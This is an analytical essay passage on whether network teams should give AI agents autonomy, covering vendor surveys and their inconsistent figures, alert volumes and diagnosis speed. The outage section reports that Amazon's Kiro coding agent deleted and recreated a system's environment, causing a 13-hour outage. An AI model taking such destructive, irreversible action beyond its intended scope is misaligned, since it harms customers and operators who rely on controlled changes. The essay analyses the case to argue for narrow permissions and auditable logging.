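Many network leaders say they would give AI a large role in running networks, but most want a person to approve its actions. Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reports on a survey of 1,000 IT and network leaders by Cisco and the research firm Omdia. In it, 80% were comfortable with a "high or fully autonomous role" for AI. That figure is made up of 56% who would accept such a role only at the approved stage, where a person approves the actions, and 24% who would accept it without human oversight.

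The answers depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, 82% of respondents were comfortable with AI making some kinds of production change on its own. Europa Press' *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes con agentes* (2026) lists changes that many organisations already allow without prior approval, including rerouting traffic, adjusting wireless settings and isolating suspicious devices.

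Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software for running networks with agents, under the name AgenticOps. Its *From Signal to Action* promotes that approach as the next step for network teams. The survey's figures are also reported inconsistently. A preview, *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), gives 1,396 respondents instead of 1,000. It says in one place that 51% of "AI-using organizations" have agents in production and in another that 51% of all organisations do. If three quarters of organisations use AI, as the survey also found, the first version would mean about 38% of the total. The preview also says that respondents unanimously wanted approval gates, which is hard to reconcile with the 24% who would accept having no oversight.

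Other companies that sell network products have published similar surveys. Nispel, an Extreme Networks executive, writes in *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* that 89% of leaders would trust agents with specific, narrow actions without oversight, but only 10% would allow fully autonomous decisions. According to the headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), 90% plan to pursue autonomous IT and 77% require human approval.

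LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026) reported that agents still mostly advise network teams, which trust them but check their work. It added that autonomous systems are becoming more common as networks grow more complex.

### Alert volume, speed and engineers' objections

The main argument for autonomy is that people cannot keep up with the number of alerts. According to Cisco, the average organisation gets about 4,100 alerts a day, roughly half of them about the network. One specialist can close about 21 a day, so investigating every network alert would take around 100 specialists, but a typical team has 5 to 15. Organisations therefore close 46% of alerts without investigating them, and some of those may be early signs of an outage.

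This is a good reason to use agents, but a weaker reason to give them write access. In Alibaba's network, a single incident can set off hundreds of alerts on each of many devices. An agent can group these alerts, discard duplicates and rule out false alarms without changing anything on the network. That could remove much of the work, since Cisco also found that false alarms take up 45% of investigation time.

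Speed is a better argument, but the time an agent saves by acting alone depends on where the delay is. In one Alibaba incident, engineers noticed heavy packet loss at 1:08 a.m. and took nearly 19 minutes to suspect the right router. They confirmed it a minute and a half later and isolated it about two minutes after that. When the developers replayed the incident, BiAn found the router in 28 seconds. Most of the possible time saving was therefore in the diagnosis, which needs only read access. Letting the agent isolate the router would have saved a few minutes more.

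The saving would be much larger at a company where nobody is on duty at night. If it takes an hour to wake an engineer and get them to a computer, an agent that can safely move traffic to a backup link could prevent most of the outage. But a script might do the same job for a fault this simple and common.

Zeus Kerravala, an analyst whom Desmond interviewed, compares agents to self-driving cars and expects them to make mistakes, "but a lot fewer than people will". He may be right, but the safety case for self-driving cars uses crash records that researchers can compare with those of human drivers, and network operators have not published similar records of the changes that agents and engineers make.

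Pepelnjak objects that people trust language models too easily, because the output looks intelligent and they are used to computers being right. The blog post's suggested uses are all read-only, and include finding likely causes in old tickets, collecting information at the start of an outage, and explaining why the network is not at fault when a ticket wrongly blames it. It recommends limits even on read-only agents, because they could overwhelm a network with queries.

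Some teams also doubt their own telemetry. EMA research described on longform.social found that 32% of network teams named data quality and visibility as an obstacle to automating routine operations, and the same share named risk aversion or governance rules. Teams that doubt their data have good reason to wait and improve it first, since an agent with write access would act on the same data and better telemetry would also help their engineers.

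### Outages caused by AI agents

As of early December 2026, no public report has traced an outage of routers or switches to a language-model agent. The Rogers, Facebook and Cloudflare outages described earlier all involved people or conventional automation.

The best-known case of an agent reportedly causing an outage at a large cloud company involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let Kiro change a system in December 2025, and that the tool chose to delete and recreate the system's environment. The resulting 13-hour outage affected a service that customers in part of China use to look at their cloud costs, and was not a router failure.

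Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation. It blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Even if Amazon is right that the permissions were the underlying fault, the case supports giving an agent its own account with narrow permissions instead of letting it inherit an engineer's.

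The lack of a known router outage caused by an AI agent is weak evidence that such agents are safe. Most still need approval to make changes, and nobody has published how many changes the rest have made. Without that number, the calculation used for 300 clean trials can't be applied to them. Companies also publish few detailed accounts of their outages, and the independent report on the Rogers outage appeared two years after it happened.

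An operator may not realise that its own agent caused an outage. Routers usually log the account that made a change, so if an agent shares an engineer's account, its changes will appear under the engineer's name. If the agent has its own account and every change carries a case number, an investigator can tell which changes came from the agent and which model version proposed them.
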